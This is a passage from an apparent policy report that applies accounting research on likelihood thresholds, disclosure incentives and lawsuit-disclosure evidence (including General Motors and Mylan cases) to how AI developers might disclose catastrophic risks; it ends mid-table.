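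Even together, these models don't predict how much a given company will disclose. Verrecchia (2001) wrote in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the field, that disclosure research had no unifying theory and consisted of highly stylized models that each explain a small part of the problem. The models' predictions about whether disclosure will rise or fall are more useful than any of the cutoffs above.

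### How companies move the line

Once a law sets a disclosure threshold, a company also has to decide whether a matter falls above or below it. Dye (2002), in *Classifications Manipulation and Nash Accounting Standards*, modeled reports with only two possible classifications, where companies prefer one and can pay to get it. As a result, the official standard differs from the one companies apply in practice, which Dye calls the shadow standard.

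Suppose a regulator requires companies to disclose any risk with a probability of at least 10%. Staying silent is worth $4 million to a company, and each percentage point by which it lowers its estimate costs $1 million in consultants' fees and extra studies. A company with an honest estimate of 13% will pay just over $3 million to get below 10%. A company at 15% will disclose, because getting below 10% would cost it more than $5 million. The shadow standard, meaning the honest estimate at which companies actually start to disclose, is therefore 14%, and the companies that avoid disclosure by lowering their estimates have paid to make them less accurate.

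A regulator who understood this and wanted companies to disclose risks of 10% or more would set the official threshold at 6%. If companies later found a way to lower their estimates for half the price, the gap would double to eight points and the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 2%. At $300,000 a point, companies could lower their estimates by 13 points, and no official threshold above zero would make them disclose every risk of 10% or more. Dye examines when this kind of "standards creep" occurs and compares regulators who understand companies' incentives with those who know less about them.

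A threshold's effect depends on how much companies care about their classification and how easily they can change it. An AI developer usually prefers to stay below a capability threshold because crossing it means paying for safeguards and perhaps delaying a release, although OpenAI declared its own Astra model Critical.

A developer could probably change the classification easily, by giving testers less time, choosing a harder definition of success, or hiring the more optimistic of two experts. In a lawsuit, the verdict would eventually expose a bad estimate, but nothing similar is likely to expose a bad estimate of catastrophic risk.

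### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A company can also avoid having to disclose bad news by not looking for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies companies that don't know how harmful their products are but can pay to find out. A company that tests its products can publish good results and withhold bad ones, unless it has a duty to disclose whatever it learns.

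In a simple example, a gadget costs nothing to make, and a million people value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. The gadget is equally likely to be harmless or to cause every buyer $40 of harm, and buyers subtract the harm they expect from what they are willing to pay. The maker earns $25 million if everyone knows the gadget is harmless, $9 million if everyone knows it is harmful, and $16 million if nobody knows.

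If the maker must disclose the result, it will earn $25 million or $9 million after a test. The average is $17 million, $1 million more than it would earn without testing, so it won't run a test that costs $1.5 million. Polinsky and Shavell prove that, with demand like this, the information is worth twice as much to society as to the maker. The duty to disclose therefore prevents a test that would be worth $2 million to society.

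Without the duty, a company with a bad result can pretend it never tested. If few companies test, buyers assume a silent company hasn't tested, and it still earns about $16 million. A company that tests earns $20.5 million on average, a gain of $4.5 million. If half of all companies test, buyers suspect that a silent company is hiding a bad result, and it earns only $13.4 million. This hurts untested companies most, so the gain from testing rises to $5.8 million.

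Voluntary disclosure therefore leads firms to run more tests and publish more favorable results, but buyers never learn of unfavorable results directly. Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, but they found no simple condition that determines which.

The economic models assume that companies can prove their results to buyers, that the state can find out what a company knows, and that nobody regulates the testing itself. The second assumption is reasonable for AI, because a state can subpoena documents and question employees under oath. The first is less so, because outsiders would find it harder to confirm a developer's published results.

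Their model also assumes that the product's buyers bear the harm. If the harm falls on other people, a good test result wins few extra customers, while a bad one may draw in regulators and delay the release. A developer would have even less reason to run a safety test whose result it had to publish. The effect should be smaller for tests that the developer needs anyway to build and sell its AI model. Developers would keep measuring coding skill under almost any disclosure rule, but they might not run a costly trial of whether novices can make a pathogen with the AI model's help.

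One remedy is to require the tests as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if the government can perfectly regulate what companies find out, but their examples show that real rules fall far short of this. US regulations required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire but not for toxic smoke. A list of required AI tests would probably have similar gaps and go out of date faster. California's SB 53 requires a summary of any assessment a developer has made of the risks from internal use, so developers have some room to assess less.

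Liability could serve part of the same purpose. If a company had to pay for all harm regardless of fault (strict liability), buyers would no longer care about the risk, and the two disclosure rules would have the same effect. The company would still want to test to learn its own costs. The original problem returns under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care pays nothing. Strict liability would work less well for AI catastrophes, because victims might be unable to trace the harm to a model and the damage could exceed the developer's assets.

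### A threshold that falls as the harm grows

None of these models settles where a regulator should set the threshold. Disclosure is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *H* its size, *a* the share of it that disclosure would avert, and *C* the cost of disclosing. A developer should disclose if

*p* × *a* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*a* × *H*).

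A warning might avert some harm by prompting software companies to patch a weakness, or laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA more carefully. The thresholds below assume that disclosure costs $10 million and averts 5% of the harm.

| Harm if it happens | Disclose if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| $200 million | 100%, so never |
| $1 billion | 20% |
| $2 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | 2% |
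| $100 billion | 0.2% |

A fixed 10% threshold, roughly where accountants stop calling a loss remote, is right only for a harm of $2 billion. It would make companies disclose smaller risks that aren't worth the cost of disclosure, and let them hide larger risks that are worth disclosing.

A threshold of 0.2% produces many false alarms. Of 500 disclosures made right at the threshold, about 499 would concern disasters that never happen. The 500 disclosures would cost $5 billion in total, the same amount that the warning about the one real disaster would save. The calculation assumes that people respond to the five-hundredth warning as well as to the first. If they start ignoring warnings, *a* falls and the threshold should rise.

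Disclosure can also help attackers. If publishing a finding averted 5% of the harm but added 3%, the net reduction would be 2%, and the disclosure threshold for a $100 billion harm would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%. If publishing added more harm than it averted, the developer shouldn't publish. The developer could still tell a regulator in confidence, which might avert less harm but would give attackers almost no help.

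Without a legal duty to disclose, a developer would use a much higher threshold, because it pays the whole cost of disclosing and bears little of the harm. If lawsuits and lost business made it bear 1% of the harm, it would disclose a $100 billion risk only if the probability were above 20%, and it would never disclose a $1 billion risk. This gap is largely why there is a case for a legal duty.

American securities law already takes both probability and size into account. In the 1970s, Combustion Engineering discussed buying Basic Incorporated, which made materials for the steel industry. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating, then agreed to the sale in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of merger talks depends on how probable the merger is and how significant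 it would be to the company.

Basic had asked for a simpler rule, under which talks would become material only once the companies had agreed on price and structure. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, one argument for that rule was that news of early talks might mislead investors, since many talks collapse. The Court replied, quoting an appeals judge, that this argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". It added that a rule treating any single fact as always decisive would cover either too much or too little, as the fixed 10% threshold above does. It also cited with approval an earlier case in which talks were material even though the merger was "still less than probable".

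NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* describes the test as probability multiplied by magnitude, which would make it very close to the formula above. The Court itself wrote about balancing the two, and quoted an advisory committee's view that nobody could reduce materiality to a numerical formula.

Materiality does not by itself create a duty to speak, and the Court noted that silence without such a duty is not misleading. Basic got into trouble because it had denied the merger talks. The Court also acknowledged that if a company denies rumors whenever they are false, "no comment" can amount to an admission, which is Grossman's reasoning applied to mergers. A company can prevent that inference by answering "no comment" every time, as can an AI developer asked about its unreleased models.

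A balancing test is also harder to enforce than a fixed threshold. Judges apply it after the event, when they have internal documents and often know the outcome. An AI developer would apply it in advance to its own estimates of probability and harm, and could understate either one. A developer that lowered its probability estimate from 1% to 0.1% would move a $100 billion risk below the threshold.

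### Splitting a risk into remote parts

A company can get below a probability threshold without understating any estimate, by dividing a risk into smaller ones. Suppose a developer lists twenty independent ways in which its model could cause a $1 billion disaster, each with a probability of 4%. Every item is below 10%, so the developer could call them all remote and disclose nothing. But the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%, which an accountant would call at least reasonably possible.

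A threshold that depends on severity doesn't solve this problem if the developer applies it to each item separately, because 4% is also below the 20% threshold for a $1 billion harm. Disclosure is worthwhile if the developer considers the items together. Their total expected harm is twenty times 4% of $1 billion, or $800 million. A single report covering all twenty would avert 5% of that, or $40 million, and cost perhaps $10 million.

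The items may not be independent. If all twenty disasters would result from the same flaw in the model's safeguards, they might happen together or not at all. The chance of at least one would then be only 4%, but the harm would be $20 billion, and the threshold for that much harm is 1%. The expected harm is $800 million either way, so the case for disclosure is equally strong.

The IASB's class rule for warranties already deals with this problem in accounting. A version for AI would also have to say who defines the classes. A developer could divide the risk of biological weapons by pathogen, user skill or the production step where the model helps, and each division would lower the individual probabilities. If the law fixed broad categories in advance and applied the threshold to the total probability of each, dividing the risks further would no longer change what the developer had to disclose.

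## Experiments on how people read and use likelihood thresholds

A disclosure threshold written in words works as intended only if those who apply it and those who read the results attach similar probabilities to the words. The FASB gave no percentages for "probable", "reasonably possible" and "remote", so researchers have asked auditors, managers, lenders and analysts what percentages they would assign. They have also tested whether people with a stake in the answer choose different words, and whether a longer list of risks leaves readers better informed.

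### The percentages people attach to the words

For *Judging the probability of a contingent loss* (1989), Harrison and Tomassini asked 45 experienced auditors at the "Big 8" accounting firms to say where each tier ends and the next begins. On average, the auditors stopped calling a loss remote at 16% and started calling it probable at 68%. They agreed more on the lower threshold than on the higher one, and the type of loss generally made no difference. Deloitte's working figures of 10% and 70% are fairly close.

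Other researchers asked about each phrase separately. Reimers (1992), in *Additional Evidence on the Need for Disclosure Reform*, had auditors, engineering managers, marketing managers and business students put numbers on 30 common expressions of uncertainty. Capriotti and Waldrup (2005), in *Miscommunication Of Uncertainties In Financial Statements*, asked 81 commercial lending staff at a regional bank to mark the lowest and highest percentage for each phrase. Shying, in *Auditors interpretations of `in-isolation' verbal probability expressions*, asked 55 auditors at manager level or above in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore for the lowest percentage each phrase could mean.

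| Who answered | Remote | Reasonably possible | Probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 auditors, asked for cut-offs (Harrison and Tomassini) | Below 16% | 16–68% | Above 68% |
| Auditors, average ranges rounded to tens (Reimers) | 10–20% | 50–70% | 70–90% |
| 81 lenders, average ranges (Capriotti and Waldrup) | 5–17% | 50–69% | 66–85% |
| 55 auditors in Asia, average minimum (Shying) | 10% | 60% | 63% |

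When people consider the three phrases one at a time, they leave probabilities between about 20% and 50% uncovered. The rule has no such gap, because the FASB defines "reasonably possible" as everything between remote and likely. Harrison and Tomassini could not have found this gap because they asked only for the boundaries between tiers.

The gap matters for a company like Alder, the hypothetical heater manufacturer, which must disclose its lawsuit at a 30% chance of losing. A manager who reads "reasonably possible" in its ordinary sense will think of something nearer 60% and may leave the suit out in good faith. Reimers similarly concluded that people agreed reasonably well about what the three phrases meant, and that the problem was having to fit every uncertainty into one of them.

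When the lenders chose among five possible meanings for each phrase, 61% picked the FASB's definition of "remote", 32% its definition of "reasonably possible" and only 18% its definition of "probable".

Individual answers also varied widely around the averages. Among Shying's Malaysian auditors, the average minimum for "reasonably possible" was 55%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Answers for "remote" varied less, with standard deviations between 7 and 13 points in all three places. The auditors in Singapore put the minimum for "reasonably possible" (65%) slightly above the one for "probable" (62%), although "probable" is meant to be the higher tier.

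People may not follow a standard's definition of a term. IAS 37 defines "probable" as more likely than not, but Shying's auditors set the minimum probability at about 63% for "probable" and about 56% for "more likely than not". Translation can also remove the distinction between terms. AASB and KASB's *Accounting Judgments on Terms of Likelihood in IFRS* (2015), a survey of more than 600 accountants and auditors by the Australian and Korean standard-setters, found that "probable" and "likely" have the same Korean translation.

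*A Comparative Analysis of Auditor, Manager and Financial Analyst Interpretations* (Aharony and Dotan, 2004) found that financial analysts read both "remote" and "probable" more conservatively than managers and auditors, who largely agreed with each other. For investors, this is the most worrying disagreement, because a company may leave out a loss as remote, with its auditor's approval, when analysts would have wanted to know about it. An AI developer and the outside evaluators it hires could likewise agree that a danger is remote when the public would not.

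### How context and preferences change the meaning

The same person may also use a word differently from one case to the next. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995), in *Context‐Dependence of Auditors' Interpretations of the SFAS No. 5 Probability Expressions*, gave audit managers cases involving events that were generally more or less common. The more common the event, the higher the percentage they attached to "probable", although the FASB meant the word to have one meaning everywhere. If AI developers do the same, they will mean a lower percentage by "probable" for a mass-casualty attack than for ordinary fraud.

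The AASB and KASB found that accountants interpreted "probably" more conservatively for liabilities than for assets. Temperament may also matter. In a survey of 569 accountants, *Probable at First Glance, but Unlikely After Closer Look* found that reflective accountants were much more reluctant to record or disclose items than impulsive ones.

These differences can arise even if nobody is trying to reach a particular answer, but managers often are trying to reach one. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, tested whether using words instead of numbers makes this easier. For example, a manager who would prefer not to disclose a lawsuit might call a loss "somewhat possible" and, if the company then loses, maintain that the phrase always allowed for a fairly serious risk. An estimate of "15%" would leave the manager less room for reinterpretation.

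In Piercey's experiment, people who preferred one conclusion gave more biased assessments in words than in numbers, yet the verbal assessments seemed easier to justify. Piercey's earlier dissertation, *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?* (2006), found the same pattern in auditors' risk assessments. It also suggests that requiring auditors to document their reasoning can have unintended effects when they assess risks in words.

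Vague wording can support opposite conclusions. In a 1996 experiment by Karl Hackenbrack and Mark Nelson, auditors decided whether a client could "reasonably estimate" how much its customers would fail to pay. Auditors who believed their firm had moderate exposure to lawsuits and fines tended to allow the more aggressive accounting the client wanted, while those who believed the exposure was high tended to insist on the conservative treatment. Both groups used the words "reasonably estimable" to justify their choice.

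An AI developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold has a similar motive. Lowering a numerical estimate costs money in Dye's model, but rewording a risk costs almost nothing, so a threshold in words should be easier to game than one in numbers. It is uncertain how much easier, because a short experiment can't reproduce the pressure of defending an estimate to a regulator or a court years later. That pressure might make managers more careful or make vague words even more attractive to them.

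### Printing numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, uses a fixed scale of likelihood words, in which "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested whether readers understood the scale. They showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each term was meant to convey.

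Some participants received no help interpreting the likelihood terms, some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". Readers' interpretations came closest to the official meanings when the numbers were in the sentence. The table worked less well, although it contained the same information. A safety report that defines its likelihood terms only in an appendix would probably have the same weakness.

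Numbers can also change how much a risk worries people. Capriotti and Waldrup told lenders about a financially strong manufacturer that wanted a short-term loan, then said it was being sued. Some lenders read that the chance of losing was remote, reasonably possible or probable. Others read a matching range of 10–20%, 50–70% or 70–90%. Lenders who read numbers raised their risk ratings by an average of 1.38 points on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.87 for those who read words.

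The ranges may explain part of this difference. The lenders took "remote" to mean 5–17% and "probable" to mean 66–85%, so the printed numbers described slightly larger risks than the words did. But for "reasonably possible", the printed range was almost identical to the lenders' own, and numbers still raised the ratings more than words did, by 1.80 points compared with 1.43.

Averaged over words and numbers, the lenders' ratings rose by 0.64 points for the lowest tier of likelihood, 1.60 for the middle one and 1.06 for the highest, though the difference between the middle and highest tiers was only marginally significant. In later interviews, some lenders explained that they had assumed that if a loss was probable, the company had already recorded it. This is a sensible inference under American rules, but it means that a reader may take a disclosure as a sign that the company has already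 dealt with the problem.

About 65% of the lenders refused the loan, whether they had read words or numbers. A yes-or-no decision may be too coarse to reflect a half-point change in perceived risk. The experiment shows that numbers affected the lenders' judgments, but it gives no evidence that numbers would have changed their loan decisions.

In *Numeric‐to‐verbal translation of probability expressions in SFAS 5*, accounting students matched 11 probabilities to the American tiers. They were quite consistent, and how common the event was didn't affect their choice of words. Experienced auditors may differ from students, but the result suggests that much of the confusion arises when people turn words into numbers. A regulator might reduce it by having developers report a percentage and then apply a published scale, so that every developer with an estimate of 30% used the same term.

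Stating a likelihood as a number doesn't make the estimate honest or accurate. A developer whose experts believe the likelihood is 15% can write 8% as easily as "remote". But an auditor who can read the experts' notes could at least see that the two figures differ.

### When minor lawsuits make a serious one look smaller

Fanning (2011), in *Unintended Consequences of Lowering Disclosure Thresholds*, tested whether lowering a threshold, which should give readers more information, also gives them a more accurate view of the risk. The FASB had proposed in 2008 to extend disclosure to any loss that was "more than remote". Under the FASB's definitions, that phrase starts at the same probability as "at least reasonably possible", but Fanning treated it as the lower threshold because people interpret it that way, as the gap between 20% and 50% suggests.

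The participants were 150 graduate business students with about seven years of work experience on average. Almost all had invested in the stock market or planned to. Fanning assigned each of them one of three positions:

- Long investors chose one of two similar drug companies and earned $15 if it outperformed the other, or $5 if it didn't.
- Short investors bet against the company they chose and earned $15 if it did worse than the other, or $5 if it did better.
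- Prospective investors placed no bet and earned a flat $10 for evaluating a company that the computer picked.

Everyone then read the same financial statements with one of three notes about lawsuits:

- The note for the existing threshold described a single lawsuit, with a "reasonably possible" chance of a material loss.
- The plain note for the lower threshold began with the same lawsuit and added three others, each with a "slightly more than remote" chance of such a loss. Each suit had its own label.
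- The slanted note covered the same four lawsuits and stated the same likelihoods. But it opened by stressing how often drug companies are sued and how low the disclosure threshold was. It also dropped the labels and put the serious lawsuit in the middle.

Participants rated how likely the disclosed lawsuits were to cause a material loss, from 0 (not at all likely) to 10 (very likely). The averages below are adjusted for how litigious each participant thought the drug industry was.

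| Position | One lawsuit | Four lawsuits, plain | Four lawsuits, slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4.92 | 4.95 | 4.75 |
| Prospective | 6.73 | 5.54 | 4.93 |
| Short | 7.18 | 7.43 | 4.76 |

Adding three lawsuits lowered the prospective investors' rating from 6.73 to 5.54, although more lawsuits can only increase the chance of a loss. Suppose the serious lawsuit has a 55% chance of causing a material loss, the other three have a 12% chance each, and all four are independent. Adding the three raises the chance of at least one material loss from 55% to about 69%, but lowers the average chance per lawsuit to about 23%. Readers who judge the typical lawsuit instead of combining the risks will lower their estimate when they should raise it.

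Psychologists call this the dilution effect. In an early experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, people predicted a student's grades after learning that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions became less extreme. The usual explanation is that people judge likelihood by resemblance. A student who studies 31 hours a week resembles a top student, but the resemblance weakens if the student also keeps a few plants. Likewise, a note full of minor lawsuits looks less like one that precedes a large loss. The mistake is worse in Fanning's case because the extra lawsuits were relevant and added to the risk.

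This experiment provides only suggestive evidence of dilution. The two groups of prospective investors were small (19 and 18 people), and the drop was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), but a two-sided test would have given about 0.08. Fanning checked whether the drop occurred because disclosing minor lawsuits made the company seem more honest. Controlling for how credible and forthcoming participants found the note did not significantly change the results.

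Prospective investors gave a still lower rating, 4.93, after reading the slanted note. Fanning reports no test of this further drop, and with groups this small it could easily be due to chance. The total drop from 6.73 to 4.93 is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance, but it combines the effects of the extra lawsuits and the wording.

The slanted note had its clearest effect on short investors, whose rating fell from 7.43 to 4.76 (p = 0.001). They would earn more if the company did badly, so they had good reason to distrust its account. Before the main experiment, Fanning showed both notes to 29 accounting undergraduates, and all of them recognized the plain one as more objective. The investors saw only one version, and people reading a real company's note or an AI developer's safety report likewise have no neutral version to compare it with.

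Fanning did not give anyone a slanted note about the single lawsuit, so the experiment can't show whether the slant depended on having minor lawsuits to point to. It also can't separate the effects of the introduction, the missing labels and the order. The published version, *Unintended consequences of lowering disclosure thresholds* (Fanning, Agoglia and Piercey, 2015), calls the tactic "minimization" and argues that a low threshold gives a company a plausible excuse for a long disclosure of mostly unimportant risks.

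The plain note barely changed the ratings given by investors with long or short positions, so dilution appeared only among readers with no stake in the result. A regulator or a member of the public reading about an AI model is in roughly the same position as those readers.

Professional readers may be less affected by irrelevant evidence. Fanning's review of earlier work describes a 1999 study by Sandra Shelton in which such evidence weakened the judgments of less senior auditors but not those of managers and partners. Psychologists found that having to justify a judgment made this effect, called dilution, worse, but two experiments with auditors found no such increase. One of those experiments also found that time pressure reduced dilution, perhaps because hurried auditors concentrated on the most important evidence.

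None of these experiments used statements about AI risk, and readers may treat a possible mass-casualty attack differently from a lawsuit against an invented drug company. If dilution also occurs with AI risk disclosures, it complicates the case for a low threshold when the potential harm is very large. A developer could comply fully by listing forty hazards, and its readers could be less worried than if it had listed only the worst.

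Requiring the most serious finding to come first, under its own heading, would rule out some of the tactics in the slanted note. It would probably not be enough, because the plain note already met both requirements and the prospective investors' rating still fell. Requiring the developer to state the combined probability of severe harm would be more direct, since readers wouldn't have to add up the risks themselves. Fanning did not test a note with such a total.

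## What companies disclosed about lawsuits under the likelihood tiers

Real companies judge for themselves how serious each lawsuit is, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides. Outsiders can check a company's judgment only by comparing what it disclosed with how the case ended. Accounting researchers have been making this comparison since the 1980s.

### Losses that came without warning

Fesler and Hagler (1989), in *Litigation Disclosures Under SFAS No. 5*, studied court cases and found that companies commonly left lawsuits out of their accounts, even when the amounts were fairly large for the company. They suggested this was because the FASB's standard leaves a lot to professional judgment and because lawyers have a duty to protect their clients and keep their secrets.

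*The scale and scope of corporate litigation exposure* (Billings, Petrovits and Wang, 2021) reports that Desir, Fanning and Pfeiffer similarly found in 2010 that companies did not always mention a material lawsuit even in the period just before it ended. According to Fanning, investors had been complaining that companies too often disclosed nothing until they had already incurred the loss.

*CEOs' Legal Expertise and Strategic Disclosures of Litigation Loss Contingencies* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict this. The study covers 850 cases in which the company paid more than 0.5% of its total assets, after insurance. Companies mentioned all but two of these cases before they were resolved, on average about two quarters after the case began.

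The contradiction probably comes from how the researchers found their cases. Chen and colleagues started from Audit Analytics, a commercial database of lawsuits that someone has disclosed to the SEC. A company that never disclosed a lawsuit would seldom appear in it. Most earlier researchers also picked their cases from companies' filings, so they could study how companies described lawsuits but not how many lawsuits companies left out.

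### What the court records added

Billings and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with suits filed in the 94 federal district courts from 2006 to 2016 over discrimination, labor practices, intellectual property, antitrust, pollution and defective products. They matched the defendants to public companies and their subsidiaries, then checked which suits those companies had disclosed. They left out shareholder suits, personal-injury suits and financial companies.

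The sample contained 75,421 lawsuits against 3,230 companies. Some suits named several companies, so counting each company's part in a suit separately gives a total of 90,255. The defendants disclosed 2,709 of these, or 3%. Including disclosures by plaintiffs, co-defendants and others raises the rate to 6%.

Most of these suits were probably too small or too weak to require disclosure, so the 3% figure doesn't measure how often companies broke the rule. Over a third of the suits concerned civil rights, where companies lost in court only about 1% of the time. A separate SEC rule lets companies leave out routine litigation and claims for less than 10% of their current assets (cash and whatever they expect to turn into cash within a year).

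If 3% of the suits carried a reasonable possibility of a material loss, and companies disclosed those, they complied fully. If 12% did, companies failed to disclose at least three-quarters of the suits they should have. Court records can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because 38% of the suits were settled and the parties usually keep the amounts secret. Even the 7.2% disclosure rate for cases that companies lost at judgment is hard to interpret, since some of those judgments were trivial.

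Counting suits one at a time can also make companies look more secretive than they are. In a separate sample of 193,712 personal-injury suits, Billings and colleagues found that companies had disclosed only 77 individually. But Johnson & Johnson, which faced about 25,000 plaintiffs over its talcum powder, described their claims as a group, which is more useful to a reader than 25,000 separate entries.

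Companies made 60% of the disclosures within 90 days of the suit's filing, when a company usually knows least about its chances. If companies decided by the likelihood tiers, they would often start disclosing midway through a case, as Alder, the hypothetical heater manufacturer, does when a judge admits a damaging expert report. Billings and colleagues infer that companies decide mostly on the type of claim and the circumstances of its filing. Another 13% of the disclosures came after the case had ended, too late to warn anyone.

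If companies can judge their chances at all, they should also disclose a larger share of the cases they go on to lose than of the cases they win. Companies named first in a suit did so overall, but the difference was not statistically significant for suits filed from 2012 to 2016 (p = 0.137). Companies lose few cases at judgment, so the test could have missed a real difference.

Companies with more debt disclosed fewer of their lawsuits, after adjusting for size, profitability and other factors. The link was strongest for cases the company eventually lost. Under the rule, owing money doesn't make a loss less likely or less material, so the researchers suspect that some indebted companies hid lawsuits to look safer to lenders. The evidence is only a correlation. In the personal-injury sample, the companies that disclosed had more debt, though 77 disclosures are too few to support a firm conclusion.

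Companies also disclosed more when investors were likely to learn of the case anyway, such as from the press or another party's disclosure. They were more likely to disclose a new suit if the SEC had questioned their litigation disclosures within the past year. Both results suggest that companies consider the risk of being caught withholding information as well as the risk of losing the case.

### The longer record

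Robert Holthausen of the University of Pennsylvania later joined the researchers, and they extended the data to 2021. *Insights on the Incidence, Disclosure, and Risk of Corporate Litigation* (2024), their summary of this work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives a disclosure rate of 2.7% for most lawsuits but over 90% for shareholder class actions. Companies were thus most likely to disclose the suits that shareholders, who had filed them, already knew about.

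For cases that companies lost, the rate fell from 11.0% in 2010 to 4.4% in 2020. The wording of the three tiers did not change in those years, but enforcement did. SEC letters questioning companies about legal risks peaked in 2010 and dropped sharply after the FASB abandoned its plan for wider disclosure. The timing fits the earlier finding that companies disclosed more after hearing from the SEC, but it doesn't prove that weaker enforcement caused the decline, because the mix of lawsuits also changed.

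The published version of *Incidence, Risk, and Disclosure of Corporate Litigation* (Billings, Holthausen and colleagues, 2026) covers 174,782 lawsuits. In 23% of them, the defendant's market value fell by more than 10% of its current assets around the time of the filing. A fall of that size does not necessarily show that a suit was material. For a company with a market value of $10 billion and current assets of $2 billion, the 10% threshold is only 2% of market value, and share prices can move that much in an ordinary week.

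Lawsuits that are minor individually may still matter together. The researchers found that companies facing more litigation had more volatile share prices, and according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog this held even for suits the companies never disclosed. The lawsuits may not be the cause, since badly run companies might have both more lawsuits and more volatile shares. Companies combine lawsuits under accounting rules only when the suits share the same facts, so a company with two hundred unrelated small suits may never have to describe its total exposure.

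### What readers could learn from the disclosures

A disclosure that complies with the rule may still give readers very little information. Hennes (2014), in *Disclosure of contingent legal liabilities*, examined what companies wrote about employment discrimination suits and found few figures for the expected loss, though the wording was more useful. Companies that said they could not estimate the loss, or that they were willing to consider a settlement, tended to face higher chances of losing and larger losses. A nontrivial loss was also more likely when companies warned that a case might be material or said they had already recorded an amount for it.

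The tone of companies' disclosures was also informative. DeVides and Hwang (2024), in *Does litigation contingency disclosure in corporate filings matter?*, sorted disclosures about shareholder class actions that later settled into optimistic and pessimistic ones. Optimistic disclosures preceded smaller settlements than pessimistic ones did. When companies announced a settlement, their share prices fell less if the earlier disclosure had been pessimistic than if it had been optimistic, so investors had apparently believed the disclosures. But companies nearly always disclose shareholder class actions, and the result may not hold for other lawsuits.

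Chen and colleagues separated two kinds of disclosure. A company's first mention of a case usually contains only public facts that its opponents already know, such as who is suing and why. In a *pre-warning*, the company states that the loss could be material, estimates it, or reports having recorded it, which could help its opponents in court.

The researchers then compared companies whose chief executives had law degrees with other companies. Companies led by lawyers mentioned a typical case about 18 days sooner, but they were 8.5 percentage points less likely to issue a pre-warning before a material loss. This difference was concentrated in the cases with the largest settlements. Companies led by lawyers may differ in other ways, and they made up only about 9% of the material cases. The result held, though, when the researchers compared companies with similar litigation risk. It suggests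 that people who understand the rule well can promptly make the disclosures that do their companies little harm while avoiding the ones readers most need.

By contrast, companies were more likely to issue pre-warnings when their general counsel, their senior in-house lawyer, was among their five best-paid executives. Legal training alone therefore doesn't explain why companies stayed silent, and the lawyer's role in the company may matter more.

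Chen and colleagues also looked at optimistic claims, in which a company wrote that a case had no merit or was unlikely to have a material effect. At companies run by nonlawyers, 73% of these claims concerned cases that did end without a material loss. In the whole sample, 2,367 of 3,217 cases, or about 74%, ended that way. If the claims came from the same cases, a reader could have predicted the outcomes equally well without them. At companies run by lawyers, the figure was 81%, a modest improvement.

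### General Motors and the ignition switch

Some General Motors cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, which disabled the power steering and power brakes and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. JURIST's *General Motors complies with SEC order over accounting failures in defect case* (2017) links the switch to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

The SEC's *In the Matter of General Motors Company* (2017) concerns the accounting for recall costs, which are loss contingencies under the same rule as lawsuits. According to the order, the accountants responsible for recalls relied on a document called the Emerging Issues List. A problem went onto the list when it reached the committees that decided on recalls, and by then the company generally considered a recall probable and its cost estimable. The accountants therefore seldom heard about recalls that were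 only reasonably possible, and the company had no working procedure for that middle tier.

In spring 2012, a General Motors engineer told a supervisor that the switch was a probable cause of the airbag failures. The supervisor told a senior manager and a company lawyer the same day, but nobody told the accountants. In April 2013, a plaintiff's lawyer in a crash lawsuit presented evidence that a part in the switch differed between model years. The company's own expert confirmed the difference in July, and the supplier confirmed it in October.

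The accountants learned of the likely recall in November 2013, at least 18 months after the engineer's report. In December they recorded a loss of about $41 million. The company had not disclosed the matter before then, even as a possible loss. In February 2014 it recalled 619,122 vehicles, the first of three recalls over the switch.

General Motors paid a $1 million penalty for inadequate accounting controls, without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's *General Motors Charged With Accounting Control Failures* (2017). The SEC found that the company's accountants never had the chance to consider a disclosure to investors in 2012, but it did not find that the company owed one.

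They might well have decided against it. After tax, the $41 million was less than 0.7% of the company's net income for 2013, so they could have called the recall immaterial. Recalling a cheap part costs little even when the part has killed many people.

An AI developer could have the same gap. If its testers report to the safety committee only when they think a model has crossed a capability threshold, the committee will never consider models that only might have crossed it. A legal duty to disclose reasonably possible dangers would then have no effect, because nobody with the duty would know about them. General Motors changed its process in 2014 so that its accountants received information earlier. A disclosure law for AI could require something similar from the start by specifying who must be told of a worrying result and how soon.

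### Mylan and the EpiPen

The drug company Mylan sold the EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions. Drug makers pay the government back, in rebates, part of what they earn from Medicaid, the US public health program for people with low incomes. These rebates are much lower for generic drugs than for branded ones. Mylan classified the EpiPen as generic while raising the price of a two-pack from about $100 to over $600.

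The SEC (2019) set out in a court complaint what Mylan knew and when. The table compares this with what the company told investors.

| Date | What Mylan learned or did | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | The agency that runs Medicaid tells Mylan that the EpiPen is misclassified | In its next annual report, that an authority "may" disagree with its positions |
| November 2014 | The Justice Department demands documents | Nothing about the investigation |
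| August–October 2015 | The department refuses to close the case; Mylan estimates damages of $12–42 million for a single quarter | Nothing |
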